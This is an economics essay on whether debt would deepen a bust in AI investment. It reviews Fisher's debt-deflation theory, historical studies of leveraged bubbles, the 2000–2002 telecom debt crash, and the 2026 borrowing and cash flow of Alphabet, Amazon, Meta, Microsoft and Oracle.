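The American economist Irving Fisher made the classic argument that debt makes a bust worse. In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), he argued that overconfidence and overinvestment seldom do great harm unless people act on them with borrowed money. This is essentially Brewer's third step. Fisher also thought the most common cause of excessive debt was a new opportunity for large profits, such as an invention or a new industry.

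Fisher's mechanism also includes a fall in the general level of prices. It starts when worried borrowers or lenders try to reduce debt. Borrowers sell goods and assets in a hurry and pay off bank loans, which shrinks the amount of money in circulation. Prices fall, so businesses lose profits and equity, some go bankrupt, and the rest cut output and jobs. People then hoard cash, which slows spending further. Meanwhile the debts are fixed in dollars, which are now worth more.

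If prices fall faster than people can repay their debts, the burden of debt grows. As Fisher put it, "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." He estimated that Americans reduced their debts by about 20% between 1929 and March 1933, while the purchasing power of a dollar rose by about 75%. Measured in goods, they owed about 40% more than in 1929 (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4).

Fisher expected a much milder slump if prices did not fall, and he believed a central bank could prevent the fall. A drop in AI share prices or in the rent for AI chips would not itself be deflation in this sense, and would lead to it only by first causing spending to collapse across the economy. Fisher also presented the theory as a tentative "creed", stated without proof, and much of his evidence came from the depression he was living through.

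Fisher's advice on measuring debt is still useful. He thought the total owed was a poor guide, since a debt due at once is more dangerous than one due years later. He suggested adding up everything due within the year, including rent, as a rough measure of strain. That sum would include this year's payments on data center leases as well as the interest on bonds.

### What happened after earlier bubbles

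Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) ran the best-known modern test in *Leveraged bubbles*, using data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose more than one standard deviation above the country's own trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. For each recession, they checked whether a bubble had come before it and whether bank lending during the preceding expansion had grown faster than that country's average, which is a low threshold for a credit boom.

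They then tracked output per person for five years from the start of each recession. The table shows the shortfall associated with a bubble after five years, in percentage points, adjusted for growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions.

| Bubble and period | Slow growth in lending | Fast growth in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, 1870–2013 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Housing, 1870–2013 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
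| Shares, 1948–2013 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Housing, 1948–2013 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

The estimates account separately for any harm that fast lending does on its own, so the test of Brewer's claim is the gap between the two columns. For housing, the gap is 4.5 points over the whole period and 3.2 since 1948. For shares, it is 1.3 and 0.7 points, in each case less than the standard error of either of the figures being compared. These estimates therefore don't establish that debt makes share bubbles more harmful, though it may well do so.

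Other economists often quote the result without this distinction. For example, Biljanovska, Gali and colleagues (2026) say that output fell more than twice as much when credit grew fast during the boom. In the table, that is true of housing from 1870 to 2013 but not of shares in either period.

Share bubbles also led to financial crises less often. Since World War II, seven of the 37 recessions in the data that followed a bubble in shares alone involved a financial crisis, compared with 11 of the 18 that followed bubbles in both shares and housing.

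Two features of the study make it less useful for judging the AI boom. First, it measures lost output, so it does not test whether debt makes shares fall further. Second, it counts only bank lending, so a wave of corporate bonds, like the ones telecom companies defaulted on after 2000, would barely change its measure of debt. This may be why Jordà and colleagues cite the American dot-com bubble as a share boom without leverage, whereas Brewer uses it to illustrate the harm debt does.

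### Business debt in later studies

The same three economists later joined Martin Kornejew to study business debt separately, including bonds where they had the data. *Zombies at Large* (Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues, 2021) covers 150 business cycles in 17 countries. After an average expansion, output per person was 4.0% higher five years after a recession began than at the start. When business debt had grown by an extra 10% of GDP in the five years before the recession, the figure was practically the same, at 4.2%. After an equal increase in household debt, output per person was 0.1% below its starting level. Business debt also made no clear difference in financial crises or in the worst fifth of recessions.

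They suggest that the difference comes from what happens when borrowers cannot pay. If a company is worth more running than closed, its owners and lenders can both gain by reducing the debt and keeping it open. If it isn't, they can close it and sell its assets. A household, by contrast, still owes its mortgage after its income falls, and may cut its spending for years. But in countries where companies find it slow or costly to renegotiate debt or go through bankruptcy, recoveries after a surge in business debt could be as slow as after a surge in household debt.

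This is the strongest evidence against applying the lessons of 2008 to AI borrowing. But *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), a study of 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, found that business debt was more dangerous when share prices were also booming. When three-year growth in business debt was in the top fifth of the data and three-year share price gains were in the top third, a banking crisis began within the next three years 45% of the time. The figure was 11% when shares had soared but business debt had grown at a middling pace, and 19% when debt had grown fast but shares had done badly.

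The 45% figure is based on only about 75 country-years, many of them consecutive years of the same boom, so the true odds are quite uncertain. Still, the combination looks much more dangerous than either part alone.

The two studies can both be right, because business debt could make crises more frequent without making the average recession deeper. Jordà and colleagues measured how severe recessions were once they had begun, and their main estimates do not single out debt booms that coincided with soaring share prices. Greenwood and colleagues measured how often banking crises followed such booms.

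### Whether a few companies' debt is enough

All these studies measure the debt of a whole economy, while the borrowing in Brewer's article came from a few large companies. To reach the top fifth in the 2022 study, a country's business debt had to rise by about 9 percentage points of GDP in three years. For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, that means about $2.7 trillion more debt than if borrowing had only kept pace with the economy. The forecast of $300 billion a year in hyperscaler bonds would add $900 billion over three years, a third of the threshold, even if the companies repaid nothing. Smaller AI companies and special-purpose borrowers would add to this, but other industries could be reducing their debts. On these figures, hyperscaler bonds alone would not put the country in the dangerous top fifth.

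Even a small total loss can do serious damage. Adrian and Shin point out that losses on subprime mortgages, the home loans to risky borrowers that set off the 2008 crisis, were small compared with the financial system. They did so much damage because heavily indebted firms held the mortgages. A concentrated loss can therefore spread widely if it falls on lenders with little equity and short-term debts of their own. A pension fund that hasn't borrowed need not sell anything after a loss, though its members are poorer.

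Whether debt would make an AI bust worse depends on more than how much is owed. The builders must owe large payments while their income is low, and have neither other profits to draw on nor lenders willing to wait. For shares to fall further than bad earnings alone would justify, either shareholders must have borrowed so much that they have to sell when buyers are short of cash, or failing builders must drag down their suppliers and rivals. For the harm to spread well beyond AI, the losses must also reach indebted lenders or make companies and households across the economy cut their spending. A company that depends on rent from one data center and has to refinance in five years is much more likely to set off these losses than one with Amazon's cash flow and 40-year bonds.

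## What debt did in the crash of 2000 to 2002

The dot-com crash consisted of two busts, though Brewer treats it as a single event. The internet companies had relied on shareholders for money, while the telecom companies had borrowed it, and the two groups failed in different ways. The busts overlapped, and the internet bust helped cause the telecom one.

### The internet-share crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of technology shares, first passed 1,000 in July 1995. It rose 86% in 1999 and peaked at a close of 5,049 on March 10, 2000. By October 9, 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114, and it did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015.

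A typical internet start-up sold shares first to a venture capital fund, which invests in young private companies, and then to the public a year or two later. It spent the money on advertising and cheap offers to attract customers, and planned to sell more shares before the cash ran out. Banks had little reason to lend to it because it had no profits to pay interest with and little property to seize. Pets.com, an online pet shop, raised about $82 million in February 2000 by selling shares to the public at $11 each. In November it announced that it was closing, and its shares were worth less than 20 cents.

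A company that relies on selling shares to fund itself can fail without missing a loan payment. When its share price collapses, nobody will buy new shares, and it runs out of money. Shareholders bear almost all the loss: founders, employees with stock options, venture capital funds, and households that own shares directly or through mutual funds and pensions. They are poorer, but few of them owe money to a lender who is now in trouble too.

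A few internet companies, including Amazon, did borrow. Amazon sold bonds in January 1999 and again in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, and owed about $2 billion in long-term debt at the end of 2000. Its shares fell more than 90%, but the bonds were not due until 2009 and 2010, and the cash helped Amazon survive the years when it could hardly have raised more.

### How telecom companies came to borrow so much

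The telecom boom started with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone service to competition and made the established local companies rent parts of their networks to newcomers. It also let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets. Meanwhile, the web was reaching the general public. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They think neither makes sense without the changes in law and technology, which left forecasters very unsure of the industry's future and, in the end, badly wrong.

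A fiber-optic network costs a great deal to build before the first customer pays, but then carries extra traffic at little extra cost. This gave every company a reason to build a large network early. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, testified about the result to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 30, 2002. The written version of his testimony, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002), describes how companies dug up streets, bought rivals and bid billions of dollars for radio spectrum, and ended up with "staggering amounts of debt" and nearly identical networks.

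Published totals for that debt differ, mostly because they include different things. The news site Quartz gives several totals in one article, and Noam (2006) gives a worldwide total.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $500 billion | Investment by telecom companies in the five years after the 1996 Act, mostly paid for with debt | Quartz |
| More than $500 billion | New bonds sold by US telecom companies from 1996 to 2001 | Quartz |
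| $600 billion | Bonds sold before the crash, by another count | Quartz |
| $1.6 trillion | Money raised on Wall Street before the crash | Quartz |
| Nearly $1 trillion | Debt the industry was carrying in July 2002 | Powell |
| Over $1 trillion | Debt the industry had built up worldwide | Noam |

The bond figures of $500 billion to $600 billion are the best guide to how much US companies borrowed from investors during the boom, though some of that money replaced older debt or paid for takeovers rather than new cable. The $1 trillion figure is what the industry owed at one point in time. It is easy to misread because Powell gave it next to the number of American jobs lost, while Noam's similar figure is for the whole world. Whether it covers the US or the world, the total would include old telephone companies that were in no danger of default.

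The $1.6 trillion presumably includes shares and loans as well as bonds. If so, bonds supplied a little over a third of the money, and even the telecom boom relied heavily on shareholders.

### The claim about internet traffic

Internet traffic was roughly doubling once a year, but companies justified the construction with a forecast based on the claim that it was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing more than twelvefold each year.

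In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, used simple arithmetic to test a common version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year and nearly 17 million-fold in six years. The main long-distance links of the US internet, its "backbone", carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had grown that fast until the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users then had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

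The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months and grew about a hundredfold over the two years. Growth then slowed, and from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000 traffic grew between 13-fold and 23-fold. At the claimed rate, it would have grown about 25,000-fold.

People kept repeating the old rate anyway. In a 2010 note to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko linked the claim to WorldCom, the second-largest US long-distance company, and its internet subsidiary UUNet. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, another network builder, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He argued from this that the US fiber supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

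Lenders had access to a better estimate before much of the borrowing. In October 1998, Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, published an estimate that internet traffic was growing about 100% a year. Their evidence was partly circumstantial, because most internet providers kept their traffic figures secret. But a lender could have done the arithmetic about modems without those figures.

Demand was doubling every year, but capacity grew even faster. On one transatlantic link Odlyzko followed, traffic rose 88% a year from 1996 to 2001 while capacity rose 165% a year. Powell cited estimates that the building boom had raised network capacity 500-fold. Better equipment added to the glut by sending many colors of light down the same fiber. Sharp (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, puts the gain per strand at 40-fold between 1997 and 2000. Much of the new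 fiber lay unused, and its owners cut prices to fill it. As a result, the revenue that was supposed to repay the debt did not keep up with traffic.

### How the borrowers failed

Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, found that the default rate on US junk bonds started rising in 1999, about two years before the recession, and attributed the rise to lax lending from 1996 to 1998. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000.

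The crash in internet shares also hurt telecom companies. Internet companies had spent part of their shareholders' money on telecom services. When they went bankrupt, telecom companies lost them as customers and had to write off some of what they owed. Powell also told the senators that investors, shaken by the dot-com crash, began to demand a return on their money. Telecom companies tried to take market share from one another to raise revenue and pay down debt. The resulting price wars cut revenue across the industry without reducing the interest it owed.

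Many of these companies were speculative borrowers in Minsky's sense, meaning that they needed new loans to replace old ones, and lenders became unwilling to provide them. By Altman and Bana's count, new junk bond sales in the United States fell from $88.2 billion in 2001 to $65.6 billion in 2002. The market therefore stayed open to some borrowers, though Powell described it as closing to telecom companies. Suppliers such as Lucent had lent customers the money to buy their equipment, so they lost sales and loan repayments at the same time.

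Global Crossing shows how quickly this could happen. It was founded in 1997 and built a fiber network that reached 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded", and 221 days later it was bankrupt, according to Sharp. Its filing in January 2002 listed $22.4 billion of assets against $12.4 billion of debts, but accounts record network assets largely at what they cost, and with so much rival cable in the ground, buyers would pay only a small part of that. ST Telemedia, a Singapore company, eventually paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized business.

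WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with $107 billion of assets and $41 billion of debt. Its accounting fraud, then put at $3.8 billion, makes it an awkward example of debt's role in the crash, but the fraud did not start the collapse. Powell noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing (2006) that WorldCom's shares were trading at around $1 the day before the fraud came out, down from somewhere in the sixties. Its credit rating held up much longer than its share price. Its bonds were investment grade until May 2002, and it defaulted within two months of losing that status. Altman and Bana thought the company failed because it lost its credibility and, with that, the ability to refinance.

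### What lenders lost

Moody's default rate for junk-rated companies peaked at about 10% in 2001, meaning that about one in ten defaulted in a single year. Sources differ on the exact peak. The first report put it at 10.2%, according to *Defaults hit new record levels, says Moody's*. A year later, the trade newspaper Investment Executive reported 10.6%, and Quartz gives 9.98%. Moody's probably revised its data as it learned more about late defaults and withdrawn ratings.

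In 2002, Moody's default rate fell to 8.3%, while Altman and Bana's rose from 9.8% to a record 12.8%. Moody's counted companies and Altman and Bana counted dollars, so WorldCom is one company in the first rate and about $30 billion of bonds in the second. Without WorldCom, Altman and Bana's rate would have been 9.3%, a little below the year before.

Telecom and other communications companies accounted for 52% of the dollars in default that year. In Europe, companies defaulted on €17.7 billion of the €43.7 billion of junk bonds outstanding, a rate of about 40%, and well over 90% of the defaults were in telecoms. The telecom industry had the largest volume of defaults worldwide for five years in a row, up to 2004, according to CFO's *Junk defaults at low low levels* (2005).

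Lenders got very little back on telecom bonds that defaulted. Just after default, the bonds of communications companies that failed in 2002 traded at about 16 cents on the dollar. The average for all defaulted junk bonds that year was 25 cents, and the long-run average for ordinary unsecured bonds was 38 cents, according to Moody's. A specialized network is worth most to another telecom company, but in 2002 the others were short of cash and had spare cable of their own.

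Final recoveries could be higher than these prices. WorldCom's bonds traded at 12 to 14 cents on the dollar after the default, but the bankruptcy settlement gave holders 35.7 cents, in bonds and shares of the reorganized company. Someone who bought at 13 cents and held until the settlement almost tripled their money, though an original lender still lost nearly two-thirds. Quartz's estimate that investors recovered just over 20% across the telecom sector is close to the prices just after default, so those who waited for a settlement may have recovered more.

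### Why the recession was mild and the banks held

The US recession lasted from March to November 2001, but the economy still grew by about 1% that year. Inflation-adjusted business investment in computers, communications equipment and software had grown by 24% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by nearly 11% in 2001. Powell put the telecom industry's job losses at nearly 500,000, but about 130 million Americans had jobs, and most households kept spending.

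Policy also helped limit the recession. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and Congress cut taxes. Cheaper mortgages supported house building and let homeowners refinance at lower cost. It is hard to say how bad the recession would have been otherwise. But the low rates also encouraged the household borrowing that caused so much trouble in 2008.

Banks withstood the crash mainly because other investors owned most of the bad debt. WorldCom owed its bondholders about $30 billion and its banks about $3 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Worldcom Bondholders Gear Up For Recovery Battle*. Most corporate bonds belong to insurers, pension funds and mutual funds, which seldom buy them with borrowed money. Banks also recovered more than bondholders when borrowers defaulted. Defaulted bank loans were worth 52 cents on the dollar in 2002, about twice as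 much as defaulted bonds. Only 15 US banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined, compared with more than 500 in 1989.

Bondholders could absorb the losses partly because they had diversified. An investor who held the whole US junk bond market in 2002, the worst year for defaults on record, lost only 1.4% after counting interest. Altman and Bana called the market's decline "orderly with little panic". The market also recovered quickly. *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Market*, the following year's edition of the same survey, reports that by 2003 the default rate was down to 4.66% and defaulted bonds sold for about 45 cents on the dollar.

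The telecom debts still did harm, mostly to the industry and the people who had invested in it. Noam found that the industry's capital investment fell by half and its research dwindled.

### How much of the fall in shares came from debt

The timing suggests that debt played a fairly small part in the fall in share prices at first, though nobody can neatly separate its effect from other causes. By the end of 2000 the Nasdaq had lost half its value, which only took it back to its early 1999 level. By September 2001 it was down 72%. It had recovered a little by the time Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom failed six months later. Most of the fall therefore came before the biggest defaults, but smaller telecom companies had been defaulting since at least 2000, so debt may have contributed earlier.

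Investors' own borrowing was also modest in total. Loans from brokers for buying shares peaked at almost $280 billion in March 2000, less than 2% of the value of all US shares, which was about $17 trillion. These loans could still have mattered on particular days, since the borrowers tended to hold the same popular technology shares. In one week of April 2000 the Nasdaq fell 25%. Forced sales probably made that week worse, but they can't explain a decline that lasted two and a half years.

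The size of the losses gives a rough upper limit on debt's role in the crash. Powell said that telecom shares had lost about $2 trillion in two years. US shares as a whole lost more than $7 trillion between the peak in 2000 and the low in 2002. Even if debt had caused the whole telecom loss, some $5 trillion would remain to be explained. And debt can't have caused it all, because telecom was overbuilt and its prices were falling, so its shares would have dropped anyway.

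Debt also hurt the shares of suppliers that had not borrowed themselves, which complicates this estimate. Cisco, which made internet equipment and had no bonds outstanding, fell 76% from the start of 2000 to the end of 2002, according to *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026). Corning, which made fiber, fell 92%. Part of their sales had come from telecom companies spending borrowed money, and those orders fell sharply when lenders stopped lending. But investors in 2000 had also priced Cisco's shares for growth that the company was unlikely to achieve under any circumstances.

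### Damodaran, Zandi and Brewer

Equity provided almost all the funding for internet companies and for most of what people mean by "dot-com", but US telecom companies sold more than $500 billion of bonds during the same boom. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specializes in valuation, was therefore wrong about the boom as a whole when he argued in June 2026 that equity had funded almost all of it. He reasoned that a bust could do more harm this time if debt funds the AI boom.

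That omission matters to his conclusion because the telecom bust is the period's closest test of his warning, and it does not support the warning very well. Borrowers defaulted on record amounts and lenders lost most of their money, but there was no banking crisis. Damodaran could fairly reply that the lenders in 2002 were mostly funds and insurers without much debt of their own, and that the next group might be more fragile, but that would mean the danger depends on who holds the debt.

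According to Quartz, Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, distinguishes the internet companies, which had little debt because shares and venture capital had funded them, from the telecom companies that borrowed. His account fits the evidence better than Brewer's or Damodaran's.

Zandi's warning about the amount of AI borrowing has weaker support. Fortune reported in December 2025 that he called it a "mounting potential threat to the financial system" and pointed to a projected $120 billion of bonds that year from the ten largest AI companies. Quartz agrees with him that this exceeded dot-com-era levels even after inflation, but it compares AI companies with the technology companies of the late 1990s. The telecom companies' $500 billion over six years comes to about $83 billion a year, or roughly $160 billion in 2025 prices. AI bond sales in 2025 were smaller than that, but the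 $194 billion that Bank of America counted from hyperscalers by early July 2026 was already larger.

Brewer is right that heavy debt made part of the crash worse. His claim that debt makes shares fall harder is less well supported, because shares in companies with almost no debt also fell by 75% or more. Debt made a clearer difference after the crash. Cisco's shareholders still owned a profitable company, and its shares passed their 2000 peak in December 2025. WorldCom's network also kept carrying traffic, but the former bondholders owned it, and the old shares were worthless.

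## How the hyperscalers compare with the telecom companies as borrowers

WorldCom and Global Crossing failed because they could not pay their lenders, and their shareholders lost nearly everything. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earned many times what they owed in interest, although by the autumn three of the four were spending more cash than they took in. Oracle was much weaker and is the only one of the five that resembles a telecom borrower.

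### Debt and income

Debt as a share of assets does not distinguish safe borrowers from unsafe ones very well. WorldCom's debts were 38% of its assets when it filed for bankruptcy, and Global Crossing's were 55%. In late 2025 the hyperscalers' liabilities, a broader measure than debt, were 48% of their assets, against just under 80% for S&P 500 companies, according to CreditSights figures in Quartz. Data centers, like WorldCom's network, appear in the accounts at roughly what they cost rather than what they would sell for, so the 48% is only weak evidence that the hyperscalers are safe borrowers.

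Income is a better guide, because borrowers pay interest out of it. According to Quartz, the debts of Global Crossing and WorldCom dwarfed their cash flows. An exact ratio for WorldCom would be misleading, because the company overstated its earnings by recording everyday costs as investments. Gerut's *Google, Meta, and Oracle are on a $1 trillion borrowing spree* (2026) quotes Anders Persson of the asset manager Nuveen, who analyzed technology bonds during the dot-com boom. He recalled that most of the borrowers had no free cash flow and were "basically startup companies". That description fits Global Crossing, but WorldCom was a large, established telephone company.

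The table below compares debt with operating income, which is profit before interest and tax. For every hyperscaler except Oracle, it uses operating income from the September quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. Alphabet's operating income that quarter was $40.6 billion, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), and Amazon (2026) reported $28.1 billion. Microsoft's was $45.9 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Meta's was $22.9 billion before a one-off legal charge, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Of the four, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow that quarter, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

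The debt figures come from balance sheets dated between March and June, plus the $25 billion of bonds that Amazon sold in July and the $28.7 billion of notes that Alphabet sold in the September quarter. Microsoft's debt is a rough estimate of $50 billion. Interest cover is the number of times operating income would pay the interest, assuming a rate of 5% on all debt. This understates the cover for most of these companies, which were paying about 3% on average in 2025.

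| Borrower | Debt ÷ yearly operating income | Interest cover at 5% | Free cash flow | Credit rating | Main other income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom and Global Crossing, 2002 | Debt far above cash flow | Unreliable (WorldCom's accounts were false) | None at most technology borrowers of the time | WorldCom: investment grade until May 2002 | Little outside telecom | Quartz, Gerut |
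| Alphabet | 0.8 | 26 | $19.7 billion, year to September 2026 | Aa2, March 2026 | Advertising | Rijo, Alphabet, Gerut |
| Amazon | 1.3 | 16 | −$42.4 billion, year to September 2026 | High investment grade, March 2026 | Retail and advertising | Amazon, Gerut |
| Meta | 0.9 | 22 | −$1.3 billion, April to September 2026 | Aa3, March 2026 | Advertising | Xinhua, Gerut |
| Microsoft | 0.3 | About 70 | Positive, September quarter 2026 | High investment grade, March 2026 | Office software and Windows | Xinhua, 财联社, Gerut |
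| Oracle | 7.4 | 2.7 | −$23.7 billion, year to May 2026 | BBB-, July 2026 | Database software | Quartz, Oracle's own figures |

Moody's ratings of Aa2 and Aa3 correspond to AA and AA- on S&P's scale, seven and six grades above Oracle's. The ratios are rough, but even if Alphabet or Meta doubled its debt, its ratio would still be far below Oracle's. The ratios roughly agree with an estimate from M&G Investments, quoted in Quartz, that some hyperscalers would owe 0.4 to 0.7 times their earnings after their recent borrowing. The average US investment-grade company owed just under three times its earnings.

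### Income from other businesses

The telecom analogy fails for the stronger hyperscalers mainly because some of their income does not depend on the data centers they are building. Telecom companies usually sold little except telecom services, so the price wars cut their existing income just as their new networks were earning nothing.

If Google borrowed to build a data center that nobody wanted, it could pay the interest from its advertising profits. Its shareholders would still lose money that the company could have paid out to them or invested elsewhere. But its lenders would get their interest on time unless the losses exceeded the profits from the rest of the business.

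Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue from advertising in the September quarter, so it could close a failed data center and lose very little of its present income. Microsoft's Azure cloud business brought in $33.2 billion of the company's $92.3 billion in revenue.

Amazon depends more on its cloud business, which made $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating income. Without that profit, retail would still earn about $10.3 billion a quarter, helped by advertising sales of $19.6 billion (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). Interest at 5% on $144 billion of debt would be $1.8 billion a quarter, so retail earnings alone would cover it nearly six times. The margin would be smaller if the cloud business lost money.

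This protection is weaker if the same event damages both sides of a company. A recession could cut advertising and cloud spending together. Google also faces the opposite risk, that AI succeeds and people replace its search engine with other companies' chatbots. Search would then earn less, although Google's data centers might still have plenty of customers.

### How much Alphabet could write off

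When a company admits that an asset is worth less than it paid, the write-off reduces its profit but not its cash, which it spent when it bought the asset. Alphabet could therefore write off a whole year's capital spending and still make its interest payments, as long as its other businesses kept bringing in cash.

A harder test is whether one year's profit from those other businesses could absorb the write-off and still cover the interest. The results that Alphabet (2026) published for the March quarter contain the necessary figures:

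1. Google Services, which includes search, YouTube and subscriptions, had operating income of $40.6 billion.
2. Subtracting $7.5 billion for Alphabet's experimental businesses, shared AI research and central costs leaves $33.1 billion. Google Cloud's profit of $6.6 billion counts as zero.
3. At that rate, a year's profit would be about $132 billion.
4. Capital spending over the previous twelve months was $109.9 billion. Writing off all of it would leave about $22 billion.
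5. Interest expense was $533 million in the quarter, or about $2.1 billion a year, so the remaining profit would cover it ten times.

Alphabet could have written off an amount equal to 119% of the year's capital spending before its profit fell below its interest bill. On the figures for late 2026, it could write off only about 63% of the year's spending, assuming capital spending of $200 billion and 5% interest on about $127 billion of debt. A larger write-off would cause it to report a loss, though it could still pay its lenders in cash.

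A loss of that size would matter far more to shareholders. Writing off $200 billion would remove nearly a third of the $640 billion of shareholders' equity that Alphabet reported in June. The company also held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, against $98.2 billion of long-term debt.

Some of that cushion could shrink in an AI bust, though. Alphabet's marketable securities rose by $90 billion in the first half of the year, but its purchases exceeded its sales and maturities by only about $10 billion. The rest presumably came from stakes that gained value or became tradable on an exchange. Prices can also fall, and Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on equity securities in the September quarter.

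### The interest bill in July

The five hyperscalers' interest bill was about $10 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2019 figure, according to Dina. Bank of America had expected their operations to generate $577 billion in cash that year, and the interest was less than 2% of that amount.

Alphabet's free cash flow was $64.4 billion over the twelve months to March 2026, including $10.1 billion in the March quarter. Dina gave the twelve-month figure as quarterly when calling the bill small compared with Google's cash flow of "roughly $64bn last quarter".

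The mistake overstates Alphabet's spare cash, but the conclusion still holds. Over a full year, Alphabet had enough cash left after capital spending to pay all five companies' interest six times over. But by September, its spare cash over the previous twelve months had fallen to $19.7 billion, while the companies' debts had kept growing.

### Cash flow by the third quarter

The quarterly cash figures for Amazon and Oracle in the table below come from Moltzen. Meta's operating cash figure comes from 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). The figures are for the September quarter, except Oracle's, which are presumably for the quarter that ended in August, because its financial year starts in June. Capital spending at Meta and Microsoft includes some equipment they acquired through leases.

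| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | −$34.9 billion | Moltzen |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Rijo |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 杨, Xinhua |
| Microsoft | More than it paid for property and equipment | $45.2 billion | Positive | 财联社 |
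| Oracle | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | Moltzen |

Amazon's free cash flow over the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, which matches its other $42.4 billion figure only by coincidence. Three months earlier, the twelve-month free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion, according to Thoelcke's *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?* (2026), so most of the deterioration happened in one quarter.

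Free cash flow also fell quickly for the group as a whole. The four largest US internet companies together had $237 billion in 2024 and $200 billion in 2025, according to CNBC figures cited by Quartz. In September 2026, the London firm Arete Research was forecasting that capital spending would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow that year (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). In the quarter then ending, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent 39% more than their operations brought in.

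Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned annual capital spending of between $725 billion and $745 billion in total. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). In July Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion and said that spending would rise again in 2027, S&P Global (2026) reported. Meta planned to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion, and Microsoft expected to spend about $175 billion, though its financial year runs from July to June.

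Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year to reach its target. If its operations brought in as much cash as in the September quarter, that cash would fall $21 billion to $31 billion short of the spending, two or three times the earlier shortfall.

Not all of the drop in Alphabet's cash flow was a sign of strain. Operating income rose 30% in the September quarter, but cash from operations fell 13%, partly because more customers had yet to pay and partly because Alphabet was building up inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet doesn't explain the increase, but it had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and it may soon turn some of that inventory into cash. Over the first nine months of the year, cash from operations rose 13%.

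The capital spending in Alphabet's cash flow statement understated how fast the company was building, because it leaves out purchases until Alphabet pays for them. At the end of June, Alphabet had received $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft could free up cash more easily. It paid shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and buybacks during the quarter, and it could stop the buybacks if it needed the money. The share of its capital spending that went on short-lived assets such as chips rose from half to about three-quarters in a year. Microsoft can stop ordering chips fairly quickly, but it will have to replace them sooner than buildings if it wants to stay in the business.

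### Oracle

In May, Oracle owed $129.5 billion, about four times the cash its operations had brought in over the year. Alphabet and Amazon each owed less than one year's operating cash. Dina puts Oracle's debt at about 2.5 times its sales, but seems to define debt more broadly, perhaps by including lease liabilities. With debt of $129.5 billion, that ratio would mean sales of only $52 billion, less than Oracle's sales even in the previous financial year.

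Quartz reports that Oracle's debt is 7.4 times its operating income, and that investment-grade companies usually stay within 2.5 to 3.5 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Oracle, because rating agencies generally measure debt against earnings before depreciation, which are higher. Even so, Oracle has little room for earnings to fall short. If all its debt cost 5%, interest would take more than a third of its operating income. At 8.65%, the rate on 20-year bonds it sold in the autumn, interest would take nearly two-thirds. Oracle won't pay that rate on all its debt soon, because most of its older bonds don't mature for years.

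Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029. If the shortfall remained at last year's $23.7 billion for three more years, Oracle would need to raise another $71 billion from lenders or shareholders, in addition to any money it needed to replace maturing bonds.

S&P downgraded Oracle from BBB in July because of the scale of its AI building. Barclays had warned the previous November that this could happen. In March, Moody's still rated Oracle Baa2, which is equivalent to BBB. Gerut reported that by then Oracle had borrowed about $124 billion and signed data center leases worth $248 billion that had not yet begun.

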